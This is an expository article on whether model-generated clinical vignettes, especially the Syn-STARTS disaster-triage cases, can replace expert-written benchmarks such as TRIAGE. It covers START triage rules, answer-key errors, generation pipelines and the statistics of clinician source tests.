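# Synthetic clinical vignettes as substitutes for expert-written medical benchmarks

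## Clinical test cases, and the argument for letting a model write them

A clinical vignette is a short written description of a patient, paired with a question that has a set answer. Medical schools use vignettes to test students, and researchers now use them to test language models. An expert-written benchmark is a fixed set of vignettes and answers that people with clinical knowledge wrote or compiled. These sets take a long time to build, so some researchers have a language model, called the generator, write synthetic vignettes instead. Some of these researchers argue that a synthetic set can replace an expert-written one.

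A typical vignette fits in two sentences. A 30-year-old woman is short of breath after a disaster. She is breathing 35 times a minute, but her circulation is good and she is awake and alert. The test-taker rates how urgently she needs treatment on a four-colour scale, and the given answer is red, meaning immediately. The case comes from *Simulated Mass Casualty Incident Triage Exercise for Training Medical Personnel* (Brinley Rajagopal, Jasperse and Boysen Osborn, 2020), a teaching exercise for emergency staff published with all its answers.

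The answers that count as correct make up the answer key. To test a model (the evaluated model), researchers give it each vignette, record the colour it picks and compare that colour with the key:

accuracy = answers that match the key ÷ number of vignettes

A model that matches the answer key on 39 of 54 vignettes has an accuracy of 0.72. Accuracy measures agreement with the key rather than with what the patient needs, so a model that correctly answers a wrongly keyed case loses the point.

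### Why researchers want more cases than experts can write

Writing and checking a good vignette both take a clinician's time. *MedMT-Bench* (2026), a test of long medical conversations, describes fully manual construction as slow and labour-intensive. Its developers had a group of cooperating models draft the material and used experts only to edit it. Starting from published cases still takes human work. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes VivaBench, a test modelled on the oral examination and built from case reports in the PubMed database. A language model screened the reports for rich clinical detail and a clear line of diagnosis. People then reviewed the remaining reports, kept 1,152 vignettes, and reviewed the cases again after they were converted to a standard format.

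Real patient records are close to unusable as a source of disaster test cases, and *Syn-STARTS* (Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons. Mass casualty incidents are rare. Nobody at the scene has much time to write things down, so the records that exist are often incomplete, ambiguous or biased. Acquiring patient data is expensive, and using it raises privacy problems. In *Evaluation of Triage Tagging* (2025), the software company Kitware also attributes the shortage of research comparing triage methods over time to the difficulty of getting the data. Even simulated patients may be unavailable. Franc and colleagues built 380 of them from a Canadian disaster database in 2024 but, as Hagiwara and colleagues point out, did not share them publicly.

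Small test sets also give imprecise scores. Suppose the 54 vignettes above are a random sample of all the cases someone might have written. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.06 for p = 0.72 and n = 54. The 95% confidence interval then runs from 0.60 to 0.84, about 12 percentage points either side of the score, so two models whose true accuracies differ by five points could easily be ranked in the wrong order. With 2,000 cases, the interval shrinks to about 2 points either side. A generator can easily write that many, which is a large part of its appeal. But more cases reduce only the sampling error, and don't correct a wrong answer key or help if all the cases are too easy.

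The last attraction of model-written vignettes is control. A researcher can generate vignettes about 500 dying patients, or about the same patient at twenty different ages. The survey *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) describes how synthetic clinical text grew from a fallback for protecting privacy into a controllable resource for building and evaluating medical software. Its account depends on a source fixing the clinical facts beforehand and the generator only putting them into words; if the generator also makes up the facts, someone has to check them.

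### The START rules

Disaster triage suits this kind of work because its answers follow from a short set of rules. Triage means sorting patients by urgency when there are too many to treat at once. START, short for Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment, is a widely used method for adults. The fire department and Hoag Hospital in Newport Beach, California, developed it in 1983, according to an archived US government page, *START Adult Triage Algorithm*. A current page with the same title, CHEMM's *START Adult Triage Algorithm*, defines the four colours:

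- Green (minor): the injuries are relatively slight and unlikely to worsen over days.
- Yellow (delayed): the injuries are serious and may threaten life, but the patient should not get much worse for several hours.
- Red (immediate): the patient needs medical attention within minutes, an hour at most, to survive.
- Black (expectant or deceased): the patient is unlikely to survive, given the injuries or the care available, and receives comfort and pain relief.

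A responder goes through five checks in a fixed order and stops at the first one that determines the patient's colour, rather than weighing these definitions for each patient. Hagiwara and colleagues use the following version of the checks.

1. Walking. A patient who can walk is green. Otherwise the responder goes on.
2. Breathing. If the patient is not breathing, the responder opens the airway. A patient who then starts to breathe is red, and one who does not is black. If the patient was breathing already, the responder goes on.
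3. Breathing rate. More than 30 breaths a minute is red. Below 30, the responder goes on.
4. Circulation. The responder feels for a pulse at the wrist, or presses on the skin and times how long the colour takes to return (capillary refill). No pulse, or a refill of more than two seconds, is red. Otherwise one check remains.
5. Response to commands. A patient who cannot follow a simple instruction is red. One who can is yellow.

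One of the synthetic cases that Hagiwara and colleagues print is a 70-year-old man with a crushed leg. He cannot walk, so he is not green. He is breathing, at 22 breaths a minute, which is below the limit. The text doesn't mention a wrist pulse, so the fourth check depends on his capillary refill, which takes one second. He obeys commands. He is yellow because he passes every check after the first. If his breathing rate were 35, he would be red at the third check, however alert he was. The woman with 35 breaths a minute is red under the same rule.

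Emergency staff remember the three thresholds as "30-2-can do", a mnemonic given in StatPearls, a medical reference work. The wording doesn't cover a patient breathing exactly 30 times a minute, who is neither over 30 nor under it. Summaries of START also differ. *START Triage* (Bond, 2011) leaves out the attempt to open the airway and assigns every patient who is not breathing to red, so no patient is ever assigned to black. The rules vary, so an answer key can be judged correct or incorrect only against one stated version of them.

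Children need different limits because they breathe faster. JumpSTART, the pediatric adaptation, sets the upper limit at 45 breaths a minute, so a small child breathing 35 times a minute moves on to the next check, whereas an adult breathing at that rate is tagged red.

### The TRIAGE benchmark

Hagiwara and colleagues tried to match an expert-written set called TRIAGE. Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald (2024) built it to study machine ethics, and they wanted moral questions with agreed answers. Earlier ethics benchmarks relied on invented scenarios, often with answers from paid crowd-workers who disagreed with one another. They used triage rules because the medical profession has already settled who should get scarce care first and teaches the answer.

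Kirch and colleagues therefore took 87 patient descriptions, with their answers, from training materials for START and JumpSTART instead of writing new ones. One source is an exercise by Brinley Rajagopal and colleagues, in which doctors in training and medical students sort 55 patient cards after an imaginary disaster at a stadium. Each card has a description and a series of questions, with the answers under scratch-off stickers. All four example patients that Kirch and colleagues print to illustrate the colours match cards from this exercise. The other source is a set of JumpSTART scenarios that an Illinois children's emergency programme published in 2016, now listed as the Pediatric Pandemic Network's *Pediatric Disaster Triage Training Scenarios*.

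Hagiwara and colleagues give the number of cases by colour:

| Part of TRIAGE | Green | Yellow | Red | Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (START) | 18 | 11 | 22 | 3 | 54 |
| Pediatric (JumpSTART) | 7 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 33 |
| Both | 25 | 22 | 33 | 7 | 87 |

They compared their synthetic cases with only the 54 adult cases, to keep to a single set of rules. "Adult" probably refers to the rules rather than the patients' ages, since eight of the 55 patients in the stadium exercise are under 18. Only three of the 54 adult cases are black (dying patients), so one mistake changes a model's accuracy on that group by 33 percentage points.

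The wording of the prompt also matters. The plainest of three versions that Kirch and colleagues tried tells the model it is an emergency doctor and that a colleague has run in shouting that a bomb has gone off at the football stadium. It then defines the four categories in much the same words as the government page and asks where the patient belongs. It does not list the five checks, so a model has to know START already or guess its result from the definitions, and the two can lead to different answers. Someone who had only the definitions might reasonably decide that an alert woman with good circulation could wait a while, even at 35 breaths a minute. Hagiwara and colleagues kept this prompt when they tested models on their own cases.

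### The substitution argument

Hagiwara and colleagues built a pool of 2,000 synthetic cases, 500 of each colour, using a generator with the START rules in the prompt and a program to check its output. They concluded that test sets drawn from the pool are a "valid and trustworthy proxy" for expert-written benchmarks. They based this on two comparisons with TRIAGE, which tested whether doctors could pick out the synthetic cases and whether models that scored well on one set also scored well on the other.

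Those two comparisons are not enough to establish the conclusion. A score on a synthetic set can fully substitute for a score on an expert-written one only if all of the following are true.

1. The answers are correct. The key gives each synthetic patient the colour that the rules give to the patient in the text.
2. Clinicians find the cases realistic. Perceptual realism is the degree to which clinicians cannot tell synthetic vignettes from expert-written ones. Researchers usually measure it with a source test, in which people judge, without being told, whether a human or a model wrote a case.
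3. Models score alike on both sets, and in the same order. Agreement between the scores is performance fidelity. If both sets also put the models in the same order, from best to worst, the synthetic set has rank preservation.
4. The cases are as hard. Item difficulty is how often test-takers get an item wrong, and the synthetic items should trip them up about as often as the expert-written ones.
5. The generator gains no advantage. A model may do better on a test that it generated itself than its ability warrants, and this extra score is called self-bias.
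6. The range of cases is right. The set has to include the kinds of patient that matter, in suitable proportions. Those proportions are its case mix.
7. The expert-written set is itself worth matching. Agreement with a poor benchmark is no recommendation.

A synthetic set can satisfy some of these premises and fail others. They are easy to confuse because a good set would satisfy all of them and a very bad one would fail most. For example, a synthetic vignette might describe a 40-year-old man whom rescuers have pulled from a collapsed grandstand. He cannot walk, he is breathing 34 times a minute, his circulation is good and he answers questions. The answer key lists him as yellow. A doctor might find nothing odd in the prose, but the key is wrong because START classifies him as red at 34 breaths a minute. This vignette satisfies the second premise and fails the first. A bare list of vital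 signs with the right colour attached would satisfy the first and fail the second.

The third and fourth premises are harder to keep apart, since models that got identical scores on both sets would show that the sets were equally hard, on average, for those models. But researchers often measure agreement with a correlation coefficient, which records whether scores rise and fall together and ignores how high they are. Three invented models show the difference:

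| Model | Accuracy on the expert-written set | Accuracy on the synthetic set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The order is the same in both columns and the correlation is 1, but the synthetic cases are far easier. A hospital that only wanted the best of the three could use either column and would choose C. If it also needed to know whether C is safe enough to use, the synthetic set would give it an error rate of 5%, compared with 30% on the expert-written set.

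The seventh premise concerns the expert-written benchmark used for comparison, because errors in it can make a sound synthetic set look faulty. Suppose a tenth of the answers in the expert-written key are wrong. A model that applies START perfectly will score 0.90 on that set and 1.00 on a synthetic set with a flawless key. Anyone who treats the expert-written score as correct will conclude that the synthetic cases are too easy.

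## How synthetic cases are generated and how their answers are checked

The makers of a test case can first fix the answer and the clinical facts, then have the generator write up those facts and check the text against them. Or they can let the generator write the case freely and work out the answer from the finished text.

Li, Wang and Yu (2023), in *Two Directions for Clinical Data Generation with Large Language Models*, called these routes label-to-data and data-to-label. They were training software to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in medical records. For data-to-label, a language model labelled sentences from real hospital notes. For label-to-data, GPT-4 received only written definitions of nine categories of signs and produced both new text and its labels. In one passage, emergency room doctors diagnose a confused man with Alzheimer's disease after a series of tests, which the researchers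 note is unlikely in that setting. They still judged the labels to be good, and adding the GPT-4 sentences to the training data raised the software's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.93. They measured accuracy on sentences that people had labelled, so bad synthetic labels would probably have lowered the score. A synthetic benchmark lacks this check because models are scored against its own synthetic labels.

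Many researchers ask the model to write a case and its answer in one request. Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 studies of generated teaching cases and exam questions in *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*. In 59 of them, the model worked from the prompt alone, without a textbook, guideline or earlier case. For *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, researchers gave GPT-4 a 2010 medical textbook and had it draft short cases with their diagnoses. They compared the diagnoses with the textbook, and a physician then judged whether each one was compatible with its case. Neither check led to a correction.

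For *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) themselves specified what a patient with anorexia nervosa would show under five headings, such as the time course and the pattern of eating. ChatGPT and Claude then turned the specifications into prose, which the team revised over several rounds.

### The Syn-STARTS pipeline

Hagiwara and colleagues also start from the answer, but they fix only the colour, and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct generates the patient's vital signs as well as the prose. For each case, they give the model a target colour, the five START checks and some example cases, and it returns the colour, a list of vital signs and a short narrative. The prompt restricts the list to a few fields, such as whether the patient can walk, the breathing rate and the capillary refill time. The narrative must include the patient's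 age and sex, the disaster, and the key vital signs that justify the colour.

Three automatic checks follow.

1. Colour against vital signs. A program applies START to the list and compares the result with the target colour.
2. Medical plausibility. The vital signs have to satisfy some preset constraints. For example, a patient who can walk must have a pulse at the wrist.
3. Narrative against vital signs. The description has to agree with the list. Hagiwara and colleagues don't explain how the pipeline decides this.

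The pipeline discards any case that fails a check and generates another, until it has 500 cases of each colour. Hagiwara and colleagues do not report how many cases it discarded, although that number would show how often the generator broke the rules.

The design depends on the list of vital signs because a program can easily check whether a breathing rate of 22 is over 30, but not whether a paragraph describes a yellow patient. Anyone who has the list can repeat that part of the check and get the same result. The link between the list and the prose is weaker, which matters a great deal because the evaluated models receive only the prose.

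### Tracing published cases

One published case is a 27-year-old woman with a severe head injury from a vehicle crash. Her vital signs are:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Can walk | No |
| Breaths per minute | 32 |
| Pulse at the wrist | Present |
| Capillary refill | 1 second |
| Obeys commands | No |

The patient cannot walk, so she is not green. She is breathing 32 times a minute, which makes her red regardless of the remaining fields. Nothing in the list looks medically impossible. The narrative gives her breathing rate, a pulse, and a refill time under two seconds, all of which match the list.

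The last field is less clear. The narrative describes her as "confused and disoriented", but the list has her unable to obey commands, and a confused person can sometimes still squeeze a hand when asked. The difference doesn't change her colour here because her breathing rate already makes her red. At 28 breaths a minute, though, she would be red according to the list but arguably yellow from the narrative alone.

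Like the mnemonic, the rules in the prompt don't cover a patient who breathes exactly 30 times a minute. They also don't cover a capillary refill of exactly two seconds. A program still has to assign these patients a category. A patient who can't walk, breathes 30 times a minute, has good circulation and obeys commands is yellow if the programmer wrote "red if the rate is above 30", but red if the programmer wrote "continue if the rate is below 30, otherwise red". A model could then lose a point for a defensible answer. The easiest remedy is to leave both values out of the test set.

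Missing information is a more serious problem. Another published case describes a 75-year-old woman freed from debris. She breathes 18 times a minute, cannot walk because of a leg injury, and is alert and obeys commands. The answer key lists her as yellow. But the narrative gives no capillary refill time or pulse, so a reader cannot complete the fourth triage check, which would make her yellow if her circulation is good and red if it is poor. The case still passed all three automatic checks. Perhaps the list included her circulation and the narrative check does not catch omissions, or perhaps the list also left it out and the program treats a missing value as normal.

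Yellow cases are especially prone to this kind of error because a patient is yellow only after passing every check, so the narrative has to report every result. One bad sign is enough to make a patient red, so a red narrative can leave out most of the other vital signs. Strictly speaking, even the case of the 70-year-old man with the crushed leg is incomplete, because the rules in the prompt require a wrist pulse as well as a quick refill.

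### The example case in the prompt

Hagiwara and colleagues print one of the example cases they gave the generator, and it may have encouraged such omissions because its narrative leaves out a vital sign. The case describes a 44-year-old man with a neck wound who is bleeding heavily, has a capillary refill of four seconds and does not follow commands. His breathing rate of 28 appears only in the list beside the narrative. The omission does no harm in this case, because the man's refill time makes him red.

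The description comes from TRIAGE. Kirch and colleagues print it word for word as their example of a red patient. Hagiwara and colleagues added the vital signs and put the description in their prompt. They later compared the generator's output with all 54 adult cases in TRIAGE, apparently including this one.

Giving a generator examples is a sensible way to get the right style, and only 6 of the 72 studies reviewed by Zouakia and colleagues did so. But if doctors can't tell the generated cases from the TRIAGE cases, part of the reason may be that the generator copied the clipped phrasing of its examples. Generating cases without examples from TRIAGE would have been a tougher test of whether model-written cases resemble expert-written ones.

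### What the automatic checks miss

The Syn-STARTS list has no field for injuries. Suppose the generator describes a man walking around with two broken thigh bones, and lists him as able to walk with a good pulse. The green triage colour follows from the list, the vital signs don't conflict, and the narrative matches the list. The case will pass unless someone has added a constraint for this exact combination.

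Odd details can get through in the same way. In one published case, correctly labelled black, someone starts CPR on a 75-year-old woman who is not breathing, and she still doesn't breathe after they open her airway. The START rules in the prompt don't include CPR, so a responder who followed them would have opened the airway and moved on.

A stricter narrative check would catch more of these errors, but it may also restrict the wording further and remove the harder cases. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the narrative consistent with the vital signs already limits its wording, and that more varied wording would be harder to check.

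Nobody seems to have reviewed the finished answer key by hand. The three doctors in the study judged only which cases were synthetic, not whether the colours were right. It would help to have clinicians sort 300 randomly chosen cases from the narrative alone. If they agreed with the key on every case, the true error rate would very likely be below 1% (the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 ÷ 300). Checking extra yellow cases would also make sense, given the problem with missing information.

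### Errors that reviewers find in generated clinical text

Omissions are common in other generated cases too. Zouakia and colleagues cite 17 studies in which reviewers found incomplete histories or missing clinical details. Seven studies reported questions with wrong, ambiguous or multiple answers. In one study, 80% of the generated items met the criteria for medical accuracy. Most of the expert reviews used ten experts or fewer, and the studies defined accuracy in different ways, so an average across them would mean little.

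A comparison with human writing is more informative, since people also make mistakes. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* compared 70 pairs of consent texts for targeted therapies. In each pair, a language model wrote one text and a physician wrote the other. The table gives the share of texts with each kind of error.

| Error | Model | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Invented information | 27.1% | 0% |
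| Inaccuracy | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Omission | 8.6% | 20.0% |

The physicians omitted information more often than the model did, but they never invented any. Only the difference in invented information was statistically significant.

Generators often invent details to fill gaps. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers found 15 instances in which the model had filled in information redacted from the original notes, including the word "headache" in one instance, and 11 instances of invented follow-up care. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a panel of language models found contradictions in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the system that wrote the clinical summaries, and found omissions even more often.

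Even when the facts are fixed in advance, a model can lose or scramble them. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had small models reword real hospital notes. For a sample of 25 notes, they split the text into single facts and had another model compare the versions. About 90% of the facts in the versions by Llama-3.1 8B, a smaller relative of the Syn-STARTS generator, followed from the originals. But those versions kept only 59% of the original facts, and only 31% when the notes ran to more than 2,000 words. Mistral, another small model, did better, at 97% and 81%. One reworded note gave a patient's blood pressure reading of 142 as the number of breaths per minute, an error that could change a patient's START category from yellow to red.

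These rates don't transfer directly to Syn-STARTS. Its narratives average about 25 words and contain only a few facts, so there are fewer chances for error. But one missing fact can change the answer in a narrative that short.

### FORMA: cases built from a graph of causes

Psychiatry has no equivalent of START's five checks. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026) tried to give the generator a specification that people could still check afterwards. Their system, FORMA, writes cases of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) using Ehlers and Clark's theory, in which five components keep the disorder going: the memory of the trauma, triggers that bring it back, a sense of current threat, negative beliefs, and coping strategies that make matters worse. Any component can drive any other, so there are 20 possible causal links.

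FORMA starts with 500 invented patients. It picks each patient's age, occupation, type of trauma and other details, then selects components and links at random to make a graph of which components drive which others. For each selected component, it also draws three statements from a pool based on what real patients have disclosed. A language model turns the details, graph and statements into a narrative of 500 to 700 words. The same model then checks the text for each required link and adds a sentence wherever one is missing, with up to five retries, whereas Syn-STARTS discards faulty cases.

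Eleven models each wrote a vignette for every patient under three conditions, producing 16,500 vignettes. In the full condition, the model received the patient's background, the statements and the graph. The no-formulation condition left out the graph, and the zero-shot condition provided only the background.

Oren and colleagues then tested whether a reader could recover the graph from the prose. A language model read 330 of the vignettes without the graphs and judged whether each of the 20 links was present. To compare its answers with the graphs, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of links that were specified and found, and TN the number that were neither specified nor found. FP counts links that the reader found although the graph did not contain them, and FN counts specified links that the reader missed. Then:

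MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect match gives +1, guessing gives about 0, and getting every link wrong gives −1. The results were:

| Condition | Specified links found | Unspecified links found | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 75% | 35% | +0.41 |
| No-formulation | 34% | 31% | +0.03 |
| Zero-shot | 30% | 30% | +0.01 |

For 100 specified links and 100 unspecified ones, the rates in the first row give a TP of 75, an FN of 25, an FP of 35 and a TN of 65. The formula then gives the top figure, 4,000 ÷ 9,950, or about 0.40. With plain prompting, the reader finds a link equally often whether or not it was in the graph, so the MCC is close to zero.

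The result held when two clinical raters and two language models repeated the exercise on 150 vignettes. All four reached an MCC between +0.32 and +0.41 in the full condition and close to zero in the others.

The graph therefore shapes the text, but it would make a poor answer key. In the full condition, the reader's interpretation differs from the graph on about three links in ten. Some of these differences are probably the reader's mistakes, and some are failures of the generator. The two are hard to tell apart because the two clinical raters also disagreed with each other fairly often. The built-in check may also be too lenient, because each model reviews its own writing. Oren and colleagues single out the Qwen models, which found no faults in their own vignettes and approved them at the first attempt.

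Even with plain prompting, raters found each of the standard diagnostic criteria for PTSD in at least 85% of the vignettes, so the graph adds little when the question is which disorder the patient has. The graph is more useful when the question is what keeps the disorder going in this particular patient, because plain prompting gives the test-writer no answer to mark against.

### Leaving the marking criteria to people

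Another option is to generate the cases and have clinicians decide what counts as a good answer. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of health conversations, partly works this way. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, its 5,000 conversations came from synthetic generation and from people trying to make models fail. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for marking the responses, about ten per conversation, and 262 physicians helped build the test. Written criteria suit questions that have no single correct answer. A criterion might give credit for telling the user to seek urgent care or deduct points for recommending a dangerous drug.

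In practice, another language model usually applies the criteria. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran HealthBench as part of a suite of 30 medical tests and replaced its usual marker, GPT-4.1, with the cheaper GPT-5 mini. They also noticed that some newer models have enough knowledge to correct poor reference answers, which they considered both a benefit and a problem. A marker that overrules a poor reference answer may give a fairer score, but that score no longer measures agreement with the reference answers.

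OpenAI used less synthetic material in a later test, HealthBench Professional. The test consists of real chats with clinicians, and at least three physicians reviewed each example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026).

### Why an answer from a rule is safer than a diagnosis

A program can calculate the START colour from the facts of a case, which is not possible for most medical questions. The Syn-STARTS generator produces a set of vital signs for a given colour. The program then calculates a colour from those vital signs, and if it differs from the original colour, the case is faulty.

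A diagnosis usually allows only the first of these steps. A generator told to write a case of disease A will produce symptoms that are typical of A, but the same symptoms may point more strongly to disease B. Suppose 10 patients at a clinic have A and 100 have B, and a certain set of symptoms occurs in 80% of patients with A and 20% of patients with B. Then 8 patients with A and 20 with B have these symptoms. A vignette for A could describe the symptoms perfectly, and B would still be 2.5 times as likely.

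It is therefore not enough for a physician to confirm that a proposed diagnosis is compatible with a case, as in the GPT-4 study of clinicians' trust. The example would pass that check because its symptoms are compatible with A. A better check is to give several physicians the text without the diagnosis and see whether they reach it independently.

The eating disorder vignettes show how much a model's diagnosis can depend on wording. In half of them, McCalla and colleagues spelled out the diagnostic criteria, for example that the patient had "lost over 15 percent of body weight". Ten versions of commercial and open language models diagnosed anorexia in nearly every one. In the other half, the researchers softened the criteria, added hints of other disorders and left information out. The models diagnosed anorexia in only about 24% of these on average. The ambiguous vignettes suited the study,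 which looked for demographic bias and needed no correct answer, but they would be useless for measuring accuracy. The researchers designed them to be closer to real patients, which suggests that vignettes with clear correct answers are sometimes less realistic.

Justifying an answer also takes far more work when there is no short rule to apply. The START rules fit on a card, while *Supplementary Data SD1 Clinical Guidelines Evidence* takes more than 120 pages to set out the guideline evidence for 39 triage scenarios. Those scenarios use a four-level scale, from staying at home to going to the emergency department now.

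Hagiwara and colleagues suggest extending their method to diagnosis in internal medicine and treatment planning in oncology. It should extend easily to other tasks with a calculable answer, such as JumpSTART or the medical calculations in Warner and colleagues' suite, because only the rules and the program would need to change. Cancer treatment is much harder, because the right plan can depend on the patient's other illnesses and wishes, and on guidelines that leave room for judgement. Specialists would have to decide the answer to each case and rule out the alternatives, and the shortage of their time was the main reason for generating cases.

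## Can clinicians tell which cases a model wrote?

The three doctors in the Syn-STARTS study tried to pick out the synthetic cases and could not, which Hagiwara and colleagues give as one of two reasons to trust the synthetic set. They wanted to show perceptual realism, which depends on the readers as well as the text. A vignette that convinces a medical student may look odd to a disaster physician, and a case that seems normal on its own may stand out beside an expert-written one.

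### Pair tests and labelling tests

Source tests have two common designs. In a pair test, the judge sees a synthetic case and an expert-written case together and says which is synthetic. A judge who can't tell them apart will be right half the time. In a labelling test, the judge sees one case at a time and says whether a human or a model wrote it.

Labelling results are harder to interpret because judges often lean towards one answer. Suppose a doctor assumes that people write nearly everything, and answers "human" for 90% of cases, whoever wrote them. A researcher who looked only at the synthetic cases would report that 90% of them passed as human. But the doctor would say the same about 90% of the expert-written cases, and has no ability to tell the two apart. A useful measure needs both rates:

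gap = share of synthetic cases judged AI-written − share of human-written cases judged AI-written

To measure how well a doctor can tell the cases apart, subtract the percentage of human-written cases they call synthetic from the percentage of synthetic cases they call synthetic. This gap is zero for a doctor who calls both kinds synthetic equally often, and 100 percentage points for a perfect judge. If the test has equal numbers of synthetic and human-written cases, accuracy is 50% plus half the gap. Showing the cases in pairs largely avoids the effect of a doctor's tendency to favor one label, because the doctor has to call exactly one case in each pair synthetic.

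Both designs need blinding, meaning that the judges don't know where any case came from. A pair test also needs a random order, so that the synthetic case isn't always on the left, and some matching, so that the judges can't succeed by noticing something irrelevant. Hagiwara and colleagues matched each pair by triage colour. Without that step, a doctor could have done well by looking for dying patients, who are coded black and make up a quarter of the synthetic pool but only 3 of the 54 adult cases in TRIAGE. In randomly drawn pairs with exactly one black case, that case would have been the synthetic one 85% of the time.

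But once the researchers have matched the colours, the test can't show that the two sets contain different proportions of each colour.

### What the Syn-STARTS test could detect

Each doctor worked alone through 20 pairs. Hagiwara and colleagues report that the doctors "could not distinguish the synthetic cases". The individual scores appear only in a chart, and the text gives no significance test or confidence interval for them. The design alone is enough to calculate how accurately a doctor would have had to identify the synthetic cases for the test to detect that ability.

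A doctor who guesses on 20 pairs will get 10 right on average, but 12 or 13 would not be surprising. The probability of getting at least 14 right by guessing is 5.8%, and the probability of getting at least 15 right is 2.1%. Under the usual 5% rule, a doctor therefore needs at least 15 correct answers to beat chance.

Now suppose a doctor has some real ability and would pick correctly 65% of the time in the long run. This is the rate of someone who spots the synthetic case in 30% of pairs and guesses on the rest, since 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65. The probability that this doctor gets at least 15 of 20 right is

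Σ C(20, k) × 0.65^k × 0.35^(20 − k), summed from k = 15 to 20,

which comes to about 0.25. Three times out of four, the test would miss a doctor who recognises nearly a third of the synthetic cases.

Pooling the three doctors' answers helps because, with 60 judgements, 37 correct answers are enough to beat chance at the 5% level. The table gives the probability of reaching each threshold.

| True rate of correct choices | Share of pairs in which the doctor spots the synthetic case | One doctor, 20 pairs | Three doctors pooled, 60 judgements |
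|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 6% | 18% |
| 65% | 30% | 25% | 75% |
| 75% | 50% | 62% | 99% |

If the doctors could spot half of the synthetic cases, the pooled test would almost certainly have detected it, so the result is evidence against differences that obvious, but much weaker evidence against subtler ones.

The figures in the last column also depend on the 60 judgements being independent. They probably weren't, since the three doctors apparently judged the same 20 pairs. All three may notice the same strange phrase in a synthetic case, or be misled by the same expert-written case that reads like machine prose. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judges per pair and ρ is the correlation between their answers. With three judges and a correlation of 0.3, the 60 judgements carry about as much information as 38 independent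 ones, and the chance of detecting a true rate of 65% falls from 75% to a little over half.

Adding more pairs would have been better than adding more doctors, and it would have been easy because the 54 adult cases in TRIAGE were enough for 54 different pairs.

### Failing to find a difference is not showing equivalence

A score close to 50% is compatible with a wide range of true abilities. If a doctor gets 10 of 20 pairs right, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 27% to 73%. If three doctors together get 30 of 60 right, the interval still runs from about 37% to 63%, even if their judgements are independent. A significance test shows only whether the data rule out pure guessing, and a small enough study will hardly ever rule it out.

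To show equivalence, researchers have to reverse the burden of proof. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, the largest difference that they would consider unimportant. They might decide that doctors who pick correctly between 40% and 60% of the time are close enough to guessing. They then claim equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within those limits. (This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit.)

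The Syn-STARTS study, which used three doctors, was too small to pass this test. Even if exactly 30 out of 60 judgements had been correct, the 90% interval would have run from about 39% to 61%, just outside the 10-point margin. The study would need about 215 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of passing if the doctors were guessing. A 5-point margin would require about four times as many.

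The result of one teaching trial looks reassuring but fails such a test. In *Pedagogical Efficacy of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data Versus Real-World Clinical Records*, Zuo, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned medical students and resident physicians to learn from one of two sets of five surgical cases. Clinicians had compiled one set from real patients, and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro had written the other from the same patients' records. Three senior surgeons had approved every matched pair. All participants then took the same ten-question test.

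The researchers decided in advance that the AI-generated cases would count as no worse than the real ones (non-inferior) if learners scored less than half a point lower with them. A non-inferiority test is a one-sided version of an equivalence test, because it doesn't matter if the new material is better. The average scores were 4.95 with the real cases and 4.61 with the generated ones, a difference of −0.335 points (95% confidence interval −1.006 to 0.337). The interval includes zero, so the difference was not significant. It also includes drops of more than half a point, so the trial did not show non-inferiority.

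The trial analyzed 386 participants, far more than the 284 planned, but their scores varied more than twice as much as expected. With that much variation, the original sample-size calculation would have called for about 700 people per group instead of 142. Since a trial of 386 people was too small to settle a half-point difference, 20 pairs of triage cards are unlikely to settle whether two kinds of text are indistinguishable.

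The same caution applies to a survey by Arnold et al., in which 66 participants read short descriptions of people with social anxiety, depression or schizophrenia and rated how likely it was that AI had written each one. ChatGPT-4o had written some of the descriptions, with clinical review, and people had written the rest. The estimated difference between the two sources was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.22 to 0.40), so the true difference could be more than four times the estimate. Arnold et al. correctly say only that they did not detect a difference.

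### Judges who saw both kinds of material

Zuo and colleagues tested what participants learned and also asked them whether each case was "real", "AI-generated" or "uncertain". Each participant read only one kind of case, so they could not compare the two. Those who read real cases called them real in 774 of 960 judgements (81%), while those who read AI-generated cases called them real in 498 of 970 (51%). This gap is much too large to be due to chance, even if each person's five answers count as a single observation. However, it comes from only five pairs of cases, and a different five might have given a larger or smaller gap.

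The AI-generated cases started from real patients' details, the surgeons had reviewed them, and the researchers regenerated any that fell short. Despite these advantages, readers noticed a difference, most clearly in the two emergencies with critically ill patients, where the generated versions scored about half a point lower than the real ones on a five-point scale of realism. The three less severe cases showed no significant difference. The lower realism of the emergency cases matters for triage, where many of the important patients are critically ill.

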